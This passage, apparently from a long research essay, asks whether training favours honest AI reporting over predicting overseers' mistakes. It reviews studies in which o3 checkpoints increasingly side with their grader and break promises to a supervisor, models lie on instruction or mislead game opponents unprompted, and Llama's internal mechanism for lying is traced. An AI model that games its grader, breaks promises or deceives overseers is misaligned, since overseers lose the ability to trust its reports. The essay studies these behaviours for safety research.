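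direct translator: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.24

human simulator: 0.01.

The wrong labels are rare, but they have a large influence on the weights. With this loss, the push on the network's output is proportional to the probability it gave to the answer that doesn't match the label. For the translator, this is 0.01 on a correctly labelled question and 0.99 on a wrongly labelled one. The 950 correct labels therefore contribute 9.5 units of push, and the 50 wrong ones contribute 49.5 units towards the overseers' mistakes.

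The translator could reduce its loss by being less confident, but it would then no longer be reporting its own probabilities. If it assigned every true answer a probability of 95%, its average loss would be about 0.20, still far above the simulator's.

A penalty on computing time could offset the difference, but it would have to be large enough. With a penalty of 0.1 per second, as in the earlier example, the translator has to be faster by at least the following amounts:

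| Predictable wrong labels | Translator's extra loss | Time it must save (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.230 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.0046 | 0.046 |

Without a penalty on computation, the simulator could use a thousand times as much of it and still have the lower loss, provided the network had room for the simulator.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect, meaning those with a recognisable cause, such as a repair that always fools people. If tired overseers press the wrong button at random, the simulator cannot predict their errors on new questions, so it has the same expected loss as the translator. A network with enough capacity might memorise random errors in its training data, but this would not teach it what overseers believe.

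Developers can therefore help the translator by leaving out questions that overseers are likely to get wrong. Christiano's proposal for honest question-answering also included having people judge between two answers only when they are confident that one is better. Both methods bring the translator's loss closer to the simulator's, but training could still produce either reporter because both fit the remaining labels equally well.

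### When computation could matter again

There are two good replies to the claim that training ignores how much computation a network uses. First, a network has a limited number of weights and layers. If part of it simulates overseers, that part may not be available for the main task, and the loss on that task goes up. Training can then favour a smaller reporter even though the loss contains no penalty for size.

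For example, suppose that freeing 1% of the network's weights would lower its loss on the main task by 0.002, and that a human simulator occupies 3% more of the weights than a direct translator. The main-task loss would then be 0.006 lower with the translator. If the losses for the main task and the answers count equally, this outweighs the effect of predictable errors in 0.1% of the labels (0.0046), but not in 1% of them (0.046).

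Honest reporting would regain its advantage if the network were short of capacity and honest reporting needed less additional capacity than simulation. This is most plausible for a small network whose main task does not involve people. If the main task already requires a model of people, simulation may need very little extra capacity, and a shortage could even favour it. The advantage of honest reporting should also shrink as developers build larger networks, because each additional weight usually contributes less to the main task.

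The second reply concerns reasoning tokens. A forward pass has a fixed cost, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use few passes or many, and developers sometimes penalise long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward. A simple version with a length penalty is

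reward = grader's score − μ × number of reasoning tokens,

where μ is the penalty per token. Suppose that a correct-looking answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. If the grader makes predictable mistakes on 5% of questions, predicting the grader raises the average score by 0.05. If it also takes 200 more tokens than finding and reporting the truth, honesty earns the higher reward once μ is above 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025.

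*Physics of RL*, a mathematical discussion of how reinforcement learning selects ways of reasoning, makes the same exception. It treats reasoning about reward as always useful for getting it, but a footnote excludes cases where long reasoning is penalized.

A length penalty encourages truthful reporting only where it takes fewer tokens than the alternative. To judge whether a long proof is correct, a model may have to check every line, while a glance at the layout may be enough to predict that a hurried grader will accept it. The penalty would then favour the prediction. A model could also learn to predict the grader within its forward passes instead of in writing, and the penalty would not apply to this amortised computation.

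### Models that learn to follow the grader

These arguments leave open what happens in real training. The most direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

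They did so by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first way, the difference

R(grader prefers it, leadership does not) − R(leadership prefers it, grader does not)

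is positive when the model sides with the grader. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, since otherwise the copies could have learned by imitation.

The two opposing preferences are necessary because a model may assume that its users want whatever the grader rewards. Models did assume this in early experiments with only one preference. To check the full method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, though the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

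They then applied it to four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

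The researchers also tested honesty. To complete a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then break the promise. The promise was broken in the following shares of attempts:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

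This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training generally removes the work of modelling an overseer. In one example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that leadership wants honesty and that the grader's tests would fail, and ends with a decision to make the promise and break it. In the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without written reasoning about graders. But Højmark and colleagues did not measure how much computation any of this took. Following the grader could have taken less computation if the developers' wishes were harder to work out.

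A reward-seeking model also differs somewhat from a human simulator. The model that breaks its promise knows what it is about to do, as Boris does, and its grader runs tests on code and has no beliefs about diamonds. The experiment shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader, but not that a model asked a factual question will answer with what a person would believe.

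The evidence on o3 comes from a single run, and a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model did not find the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on the training run. There may also have been a problem with the documents, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their method reliable and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

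Other researchers are trying to explain why such tendencies spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to earn more reward. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action, but a trait correlated with high quality also became more common, and a trait correlated with poor quality became rarer.

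Suppose the overseers mislabel one answer in twenty. Half of a model's outputs match the grader's predicted label and always receive a reward of 1, while the other half are honest and receive 0.95 on average. The covariance between matching the prediction and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the average reward is 0.975. If outputs multiply in proportion to their reward, the share that matches the prediction grows by the covariance divided by the average reward, from 50% to 51.3% in one round, and reaches about 93% after 50. Using little computation is also a trait, but it spreads only if it goes with higher reward, which a length penalty can cause.

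Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread during reinforcement learning and tests it on several training setups and models.

Variety in the training tasks may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 attempts at each. A skill that works for only one kind gets 100 attempts of practice, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can improve across all 100,000 if what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided it gives an advantage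 on average and carries over at least as well as specialised skills.

One reader objected that the toy model needs to account for the resources required to learn each skill. If reasoning about the grader works only when the network also learns a separate skill for every task, it may not be worth learning. But if it replaces many of those skills, it may take fewer resources overall, and a limit on capacity would then help it spread.

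But honest reporting could be as general as reward-seeking. A model that has learned to state what it has worked out can do so about cars, code and diamonds, so it too would get practice on every task. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with specialised skills and leaves out honest reporting. Training on varied tasks gives neither strategy a higher reward unless graders make predictable mistakes, in which case the model has more chances to learn what those mistakes are.

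## What lying costs language models

Højmark and colleagues did not measure how much computation o3's broken promises took. Morales and colleagues came closer by telling language models to lie and counting the reasoning tokens. Theirs is the most direct test so far of whether models need extra effort to lie, much as people do.

### Truth-tellers, liars and the indifferent

The test used 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some required applying a rule, such as deciding whether a hamburger needs refrigerating if all meat does. Others were about facts, such as how most people define fraud, or about what somebody ought to do. Three open models answered them: two small ones, Google's Gemma-4-e4b and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b, and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B.

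An instruction gave the model one of three roles: a truth-teller, who always says what is true, a liar, who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter", who is indifferent to the truth. In every role, the model had to think step by step and then answer with a single letter. The final data contain 20 complete rounds of questions and roles for Gemma, 19 for GPT-OSS and 11 for Qwen.

When told to answer truthfully, the models chose the correct option at least 99.9% of the time, and when told to lie, they chose a wrong one 96–98% of the time. Morales and colleagues excluded the answers that didn't follow these instructions. They compared the logarithms of the token counts so that a few very long pieces of reasoning would not dominate the averages. For Qwen, the average logarithm was 1.14 lower for truthful answers than for lies, which corresponds to a ratio of e^(−1.14) ≈ 0.32, or 68% fewer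 tokens.

| Model | Saving from truth over lies | Lie (truth = 100) | Indifferent (truth = 100) | Correct when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% | 111 | 110 | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% | 204 | 207 | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% | 313 | 405 | 41.2% |

Gemma's token figures leave out answers given without any reasoning. Gemma skipped the reasoning for 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller, 8.2% in the indifferent role and 5.8% as a liar. Counting these answers as zero tokens would widen the gap between truths and lies from a tenth to roughly a third. Gemma probably skipped reasoning on the easiest questions, so the truthful answers still counted may be the ones that needed more thought.

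Answers with more tokens also took longer. On the researchers' own machines, completion time followed the token count almost perfectly, and even for GPT-OSS, which ran over the internet, the rank correlation was 0.78. People take about 18% longer to lie in computer tasks, a far smaller increase than Qwen's in reasoning tokens. The two increases aren't directly comparable, though, because a person's response time includes reading the question and pressing a key, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out.

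### The role that should have needed least

The indifferent role needed more tokens than truth-telling in all three models, although Morales and colleagues had predicted that it would need the fewest. It needed about as many tokens as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than lying in Qwen.

This fits poorly with the view that the extra tokens measure the load of lying. If a liar uses some of its extra tokens to suppress the truth and choose a lie, and the rest for whatever any unusual role requires, then a truly indifferent speaker would need only the rest. With token use for truth-telling set to 100, the role alone would account for 10 of the liar's 11 extra units in Gemma. In GPT-OSS and Qwen, the indifferent speaker used more tokens than the liar (107 against 104, and 305 against 213), so the role would account for the liar's whole excess and leave nothing for suppressing the truth.

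However, the models probably did not ignore which option was true, since all three were far from the 25% accuracy that random choices would give. If every answer was either deliberate or random, Gemma deliberately chose a false option in about 52% of cases, while Qwen deliberately chose the true one in about 22% and GPT-OSS in about 68%. Other explanations also fit these figures, such as a preference for options that sound good. Still, GPT-OSS seems to have often worked out the truth and reported it in this role.

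GPT-OSS is therefore the most informative of the three. It told the truth three times out of four and still wrote twice as many tokens as it did when playing a truth-teller. Its false answers could explain the whole difference only if they typically took about 21 times as many tokens as a truth-teller's answers, since

0.239 × ln 21 ≈ ln 2.07,

where 0.239 is the share of its answers that were false. That is hard to believe. Much of the extra reasoning must have gone into something other than replacing a true answer with a false one.

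One possible explanation is a flaw in the instructions, which told a speaker with no regard for truth to think carefully. This contradiction sometimes comes up in GPT-OSS's reasoning. It may have added load to the indifferent role but not to the liar's role. If so, subtracting one role's load from the other's underestimates the load of lying itself. The experiment can't separate the load of lying from the load added by the contradiction.

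### Why the liars wrote more

A truth-teller can stop after finding the correct option, but a liar must then choose among three false ones. In one example, GPT-OSS finds the correct option, rules it out, lists the other three as false and picks the first. People also need time to choose a lie. When students had two possible lies about a coloured square, choosing between them accounted for more than half of the delay. Questions with only two options would remove this choice. If the models' lies then took no more tokens than their true answers, the extra tokens would have come only from choosing among false options. A human simulator, like Clara, would not have to choose among lies.

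The true answer may also interfere with the false one, as it seems to in people. People struggle to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour, which is known as the Stroop effect. Morales and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Patel and colleagues found a similar effect in language models.

Some of the reasoning resembles a listener model. For example, Qwen's reasoning includes the idea that a liar should prefer a plausible false answer, although there was nobody to convince. Morales and colleagues present passages like this as examples and did not count them, so nobody knows how many of the extra tokens went into choosing a false answer, suppressing the truth or thinking about a listener.

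A simpler possibility is that the liar's role is harder to understand. One passage of Qwen's reasoning is about whether a liar has to select a false option or whether the role affects only what the liar says about its selection. A passage of Gemma's reasoning ends with a check that the chosen option is false. A control role, such as always giving the letter after the correct one, could measure this effect. The model would also have to interpret an odd rule and avoid the correct answer, but it would have no reason to think about lying.

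On questions that required applying a rule, Gemma's lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truths, but on factual questions there was no reliable difference. Morales and colleagues suggest that factual questions involved too few steps of reasoning for a difference to appear. But if lying adds a fixed number of steps, the percentage gap should have been largest on the simplest questions, where those steps would make up a larger share of the reasoning. The result fits better if lying makes a model go back over its earlier steps, or if Gemma's tendency to skip easy questions distorted the comparison.

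The last explanation matters most to the argument about honest AI. Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an instruction to lie conflicts with that training. Qwen's reasoning sometimes suggests that the role may be a test of whether it will break its guidelines. Morales and colleagues suggest that models may need extra tokens to settle this conflict, and that a model without such training might lie with little effort.

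The argument is that training tends to produce honest reports because they are easier to produce than lies. This becomes circular if lying is harder only because developers have already trained the model to be honest, since that difficulty can't explain why training would make it honest in the first place. Comparing copies of one model from before and after its honesty training would show how much of the difficulty comes from that training.

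### Do reasoning tokens measure effort?

All of this assumes that reasoning tokens are comparable to human response time. The main evidence comes from Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about coloured grids. They counted the models' tokens instead of timing them because a model's running time depends largely on its hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the grid puzzles were the most.

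*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations between response times and token counts for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was 0.97 across types of problem, though this rests on only seven points. It averaged 0.57 across problems of the same type, which means the two measures shared roughly a third of their variation. The lower figure matters more here, because a lie and a truthful answer to the same question differ much less than arithmetic and a grid puzzle do.

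Critics replied that a correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of the tasks, and removed it in one condition. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model's reasoning was also about as long for single-digit addition as for double-digit addition, which takes people longer. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have learned to write more about harder problems because their training data pair such problems with longer solutions.

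Hu and Wang tested this objection on two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort settings. The settings hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, which suggests that they set an upper limit on length. This weakens part of the objection, because a setting that barely changes the length of the reasoning can't be used to test whether length matters. It does not explain why the models stayed accurate with no reasoning at all.

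The correlation with human response times stayed almost the same at every setting, at about 0.89 across problem types. Harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, using 168 arithmetic problems where Vankov and colleagues had compared only 12. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people when a problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern.

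Hu and Wang infer that a model learns during training how much to write about each kind of problem. They cite work on models trained to imitate the written reasoning of other models. The imitators still write long reasoning, but its length correlates less closely with human response times, at 0.34 on average against 0.64 for the models they imitate. Token counts therefore depend on how a model was trained as well as on how hard the problem is. A model could likewise have learned to write at length whenever someone asks it to lie, whether or not the lie requires it.

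Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that require finding the best explanation of some facts. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking effort clearly correlated with human response times, even after controlling for problem length, which affects reading time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words. In that study, o4-mini wrote more about the items that people were slow to judge, but the overall results did not support a general match between tokens and human effort.

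Even a perfect match would not be enough to show that token counts measure the load of lying. These studies compare easy problems with hard ones, whereas Morales and colleagues compare different instructions for the same problem. To show that tokens also measure the load that instructions add, researchers would need to give a model something else to keep track of while it answers and see whether its reasoning gets longer.

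Researchers could also limit the models' reasoning and test whether this impairs lying more than truth-telling. Gemma's results offer a hint. As a liar, it answered 245 times without written reasoning and failed to lie only about 155 times in total. Even if all those failures came in answers without written reasoning, Gemma still told about 90 lies without it.

### Misleading an opponent without instructions

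A model that lies without being told to has not been given a liar's role to interpret. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play games in which two players each choose A or B. In one game, the model earns 20 points if the choices match, and its opponent earns 20 if they differ. The model chooses first, in secret, and then sends the opponent a message. If it chose A but says it chose B, an opponent who believes it will also choose A, and the model wins. The instructions tell the model to earn as many points as possible and do not mention deception.

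Every model misreported its choice in at least some versions of the games. Eleven of the 18 did so less often when the opponent had already chosen and a false message could no longer help. All four reasoning models produced significantly longer reasoning when their message contradicted their choice. Taylor and Bergen compared the lengths with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks them all together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

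GPT-OSS-120B was one of the four models, so its reasoning tends to be longer when it says something false, whether or not someone asked it to. This counts against the idea that the whole effect comes from interpreting a role. It doesn't rule out a conflict with honesty training, another cause Taylor and Bergen suggest.

But the models chose when to mislead, so the longer reasoning may have led them to do it. A model that thinks for longer has more chance of working out that a false message would benefit it. Two of the four reasoning models, Magistral and the "Thinking" version of Qwen 3, have close counterparts that weren't trained to reason, and they misled their opponents much more often in the competitive game than those counterparts did. (In the moral dilemmas of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, deliberation made models more honest.) The games also differ. In one version nobody can earn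 points, so there is little to think about and no reason to mislead. Pooling the games could therefore show longer reasoning before false messages even if writing them took no extra effort.

Taylor and Bergen searched the reasoning for words such as "mislead" and "trick" and, after allowing for its length, found mixed evidence that these words were more common before false messages. In a separate test, when they told Llama 3 70B that its opponent could also see the points at stake, the model misreported its choice significantly less often in the competitive game. What the listener knows can therefore affect whether a model misleads, but the test did not measure how much computation misleading takes.

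### A lie inside the forward pass

Models that don't write separate reasoning can also lie, and they may write fewer tokens when they do. Morales and colleagues mention a 2024 hackathon project that found this in GPT-3.5-turbo. Any extra work that lying requires of such a model has to happen inside its forward passes.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for this work in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and told it either to answer normally or to lie.

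The model has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes it. Each part adds its result to a list of numbers called the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this conversion after each layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there.

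Before a chat model answers, it processes a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of its own. When Huan and colleagues asked for a lie about Australia's capital, the late layers strongly favoured "Canberra", the true answer, at the question mark. A couple of tokens later, in the middle of the formatting, they varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last formatting token, the model settled on "Melbourne". The false answer therefore replaced the true one over successive tokens, not at a particular layer.

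This order resembles the human steps, with the truth coming to mind before the lie. But the logit lens shows only what a hidden state would produce, which the model may not go on to use. Huan and colleagues therefore also set the output of chosen parts of the model to zero and checked whether it still lied, averaging the results over 200 prompts.

Switching off MLPs at the formatting tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time, often made the model tell the truth despite the instruction to lie. The effect was strongest in the first half of the network. Switching off the same MLPs did little harm when the model was supposed to answer truthfully. Blocking particular connections showed that the formatting tokens pick up the subject of the question ("Australia") around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and that the last token collects the result around layer 13. Another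 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

Lying seems to depend on very few of the model's attention heads. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 of its 1,024 heads (32 per layer), too many to test, so Huan and colleagues chose them one at a time. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it switched off, looked for the best second head, and so on. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked normally and falsely when told to lie. With 12 heads switched off, instructing the model to lie produced false answers only about as often as ordinary error did.

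The model does this extra work without taking any extra time. The formatting tokens pass through all 32 layers whether it lies or not, so neither measuring computing time nor penalizing it would distinguish a lie from a truthful answer. The difference is that a lie depends on the MLPs at these positions, which a truthful answer uses little. Lying would put the model at a disadvantage only if the network were short of capacity and had a better use for those MLPs.

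It is less certain how much of this work is specific to lying. Huan and colleagues conclude that the formatting tokens serve as a scratchpad specifically for lies. But their truthful prompts only asked a question, while the lying prompts also contained an unusual instruction that the model had to carry forward to its answer. If the 12 heads carry that instruction, switching them off would make the model answer as if it hadn't been asked to lie. A better comparison would ask for Australia's largest city, because the model would have to use an extra piece of the prompt to reach the true answer, "Sydney".

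Some evidence suggests that the mechanism also operates when a model hasn't been told to lie. Huan and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and one for the truth, and found the direction in which the hidden states differed. When the prompt asked for lies, pushing the hidden states towards honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. The same push made a simulated salesperson, whose only goal was to sell, more honest over three rounds of conversation with a buyer, which usually reduced its sales.

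### Lies and learned mistakes

The models in these studies gave misleading answers because they were instructed to or because it helped them achieve a goal. They usually had access to the true answer, either because they could answer the question correctly or because it concerned a choice they had just made. None of them had learned from an overseer's labels to say what the overseer would believe, as a human simulator does. The studies therefore measure what Boris does, while a human simulator is more like Clara.

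Huan and colleagues compared a model's hidden states behind true answers, lies, and mistakes made while trying to answer correctly. The mistakes were generally closer to the true answers than the lies were, which suggests that lies and mistakes could be told apart inside a network. A human simulator has no instruction to deceive and no truth to hold back, so its false answers might look more like mistakes. If so, a test that detects lies by the computation they involve could miss them.

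To measure this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model to answer questions about used cars. The first copy would learn from correct labels. The second would learn from overseers who always miss a crash after a good repair, and nothing in its training would mention lying. Researchers could then give both copies new cars with well-repaired damage, compare their reasoning tokens, and use the logit lens on the second copy to see whether "crashed" appears before it answers that the car has never crashed. If it does, the second copy is working out the truth first, as Boris does. If it doesn't, the extra tokens a model writes when told to lie don't show how much computation the second copy's answers take.

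## What people and models answer with less or more time to think

People need extra time for a lie because carrying it out takes work, but the delay doesn't show whether they would choose to lie. If Boris badly wants the sale, he may decide to say "no" before the buyer has finished the question, and his "no" can still come slightly later than Anna's "yes". An instructed lie can therefore be slow even if a tempted person's first impulse is to cheat.

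*Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (Foerster, Pfister and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes experiments that tell people to lie from those that let them lie for their own benefit. When people were told to lie in computer tasks, their lies took about a tenth of a second longer than truths. Experiments that tempt people to lie typically give hurried participants between 5 and 20 seconds, which is plenty of time to give either answer, so the limit mainly affects which one they choose.

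### Dice under a cup

In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) put a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only the student rolling it could see the result. Students reported their roll and earned more money for higher numbers. Nobody could tell whether an individual student had lied, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher group average indicates lying.

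In the first experiment, students rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll. The other two rolls made a false report easier to excuse, because reporting a five feels less dishonest if a five did come up, even on the wrong roll. Students with 20 seconds to finish reported 4.56 on average, and those with no limit reported 3.87. In the second experiment, students rolled only once. Those with eight seconds to answer reported 4.38 on average, and those with no limit reported 3.42. Each experiment had 72 usable participants.

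We can turn these averages into a rough share of liars. If a share p of the students report a six whatever they rolled, and the rest are honest, then

average report = 3.5 × (1 − p) + 6 × p = 3.5 + 2.5p.

An average of 4.38 gives p ≈ 0.35, so about a third of the hurried students in the second experiment would have lied. Apparently none of those with time to think did. Shalvi and his co-authors concluded that people's automatic tendency is to serve themselves, and that they need time to overcome it.

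The result did not hold up in two preregistered replications of the second experiment, reported in *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020). Time pressure did not increase cheating among the 428 participants in the first replication or the 297 in the second. The first replication's results were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one, and the second's were almost 10 times as likely. The first replication tested people in large groups, unlike the original, but the second used small groups and got the same result.

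Cheating on a die roll also takes very little thought. A student knows before rolling that six pays best and can report it without looking at the die, so the student, like Clara, doesn't need to know the truth.

### Lying to another player

Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, points out that Shalvi's participants knew the best-paid answer before the clock started. He wanted a task where participants had to work it out. He told 1,013 Americans online that they would belong to Group 1 or Group 2 and would have to report which. If they told the truth, they and another participant got 10 cents each. If they lied, they got 20 cents and the other person got 9. They learned their group number only on the screen where they had to answer. He asked some to answer within five seconds and others to think for at least 30.

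Of the hurried participants, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those who had to wait. Capraro's explanation is that people learn habits that serve them well in daily life. Honesty usually benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly, so it becomes a quick response, and people need time to notice that a single anonymous game is different. This resembles amortisation because the work of learning the habit was done earlier, so a quick honest answer needn't mean that honesty takes less work in itself.

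Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, fixed two problems with this design. In the earlier version, a lie raised the total payment from 20 to 29 cents, so it did some good overall. The honest answer was also always the number on the screen, so hurried people might have just typed what they saw. In the new version, a lie moved five cents from the other player to the liar, and about half of the 1,389 participants saw the other player's group number instead of their own. To answer honestly, these participants had to infer their own number, for example that they were in Group 1 if the other player was in Group 2.

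People who saw the other player's number were more honest, even though honesty took an extra step and lying only required copying the number on the screen, so ease didn't decide what they chose. But time pressure reliably raised honesty only among people who saw their own number. The hurried participants took over ten seconds on average, and only 8.4% met the five-second limit, so their answers were hardly first impulses. Both studies compared hurried people with people who had to wait, so waiting may have reduced honesty rather than hurry increasing it.

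### Does the victim matter?

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 73 experiments with 12,711 participants in total. The team included Shalvi and Rand, whose own studies had found opposite results. Each experiment gave participants a chance to profit by lying and pushed some of them to rely on intuition, for example with a deadline, a distracting task or lack of sleep.

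In 57 of the experiments, lying hurt no identifiable person because the loss fell on something like the research budget. Relying on intuition made the odds of lying in these about 1.46 times as high (a log odds ratio of 0.38). If 40% of people lie under normal conditions, this would raise the share to about 49%. In the other 16 experiments, a lie hurt an identifiable person, usually another participant, and intuition had no reliable effect (a log odds ratio of −0.04). Köbis and his co-authors suggest that people have quick impulses both to help themselves and to avoid harming others, and that these cancel out when there is an identifiable victim.

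The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The difference between the two groups of experiments narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). When the researchers analysed only the seven most precise experiments, intuition made people more dishonest when there was no clear victim and more honest when there was one. But all four of the precise experiments with a victim came from Capraro and his colleagues, so the evidence that intuition makes people more honest depends heavily on one kind of game. Only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure. The most common method, used in 30, was to tire people out first, and later research has cast doubt on whether that affects behaviour much.

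Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the explanation directly with 764 people in China, again with a registered plan. Participants rolled virtual dice on their phones and reported the first roll, either within 13 seconds or in their own time. Some believed they were sharing a pot of seven yuan with another player, who would get less if they reported more. The others believed they were playing only for themselves. The program recorded the real rolls, so the researchers could identify each cheat.

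The table gives the share of people who answered honestly in this experiment and in the two group-number games.

| Task | In a hurry | With more time |
|---|---|---|
| First group-number game | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| Second game, own number shown | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| Second game, other player's number shown | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Phone dice, no clear victim | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Phone dice, clear victim | 69.1% | 70.7% |

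Time pressure did not reliably change how much people cheated in the phone dice task, with or without a victim. People cheated more when there was a victim, perhaps because sharing a pot felt like a competition. The researchers had expected the opposite. Some people may also have guessed that the program recorded their rolls, which would have discouraged cheating in every condition.

On this evidence, people have no general first impulse to be honest or to cheat. *Honesty requires time*, a reply by Shalvi's group to Foerster and colleagues, grants that the immediate decision is honest in some settings. People's behavior under time pressure seems to depend on the game, and a deadline often changes little. This does not conflict with the finding that instructed lies are slower.

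### Models that answer at once

Yuan and colleagues say that people become less honest when they have time to think, and they contrast their language models with people on this point. They cite only Capraro's two studies for the effect of time pressure, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Their results for the models don't depend on the contrast.

In one dilemma, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate did. You can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. To get an immediate answer, the researchers read off the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" straight after the question. In other runs, the model first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoned without a set length. The main tests used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families.

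When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. Reasoning raised that share, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Reasoning also helped with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the amount the researchers asked for made little difference.

The extra computation may be only part of the cause. In many of the cases where a model changed its answer, the request to reason changed it before the model had written any reasoning. A request to think carefully may suggest that the question is a moral one or that someone will examine the answer.

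Yuan and colleagues also doubt that the models choose honesty because of the arguments in their reasoning. They gave another model the reasoning Gemma had written, cut off just before the decision, and asked it to predict Gemma's choice. Its predictions were correct about 97% of the time when Gemma chose honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma chose deception, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

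The model that predicted the decisions from the reasoning guessed "honest" for 97% of the honest cases and 47% of the deceptive ones. If the reasoning had been uninformative, the two rates would have been equal. Since half the cases were honest and half deceptive, the predictions were right about 75% of the time overall. The reasoning does contain clues to the decision, though it often reads like a balanced list of pros and cons even when the model that wrote it ends up recommending deception.

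Reasoning also tended to change different models' answers in different dilemmas. For each pair of models, Yuan and colleagues counted the dilemmas in which reasoning changed at least one model's choice from deceptive to honest. On average, both models changed in only 17% of these dilemmas. If reasoning worked by uncovering a good argument for honesty, one might expect different models to change in the same dilemmas.

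### Why deceptive choices flip

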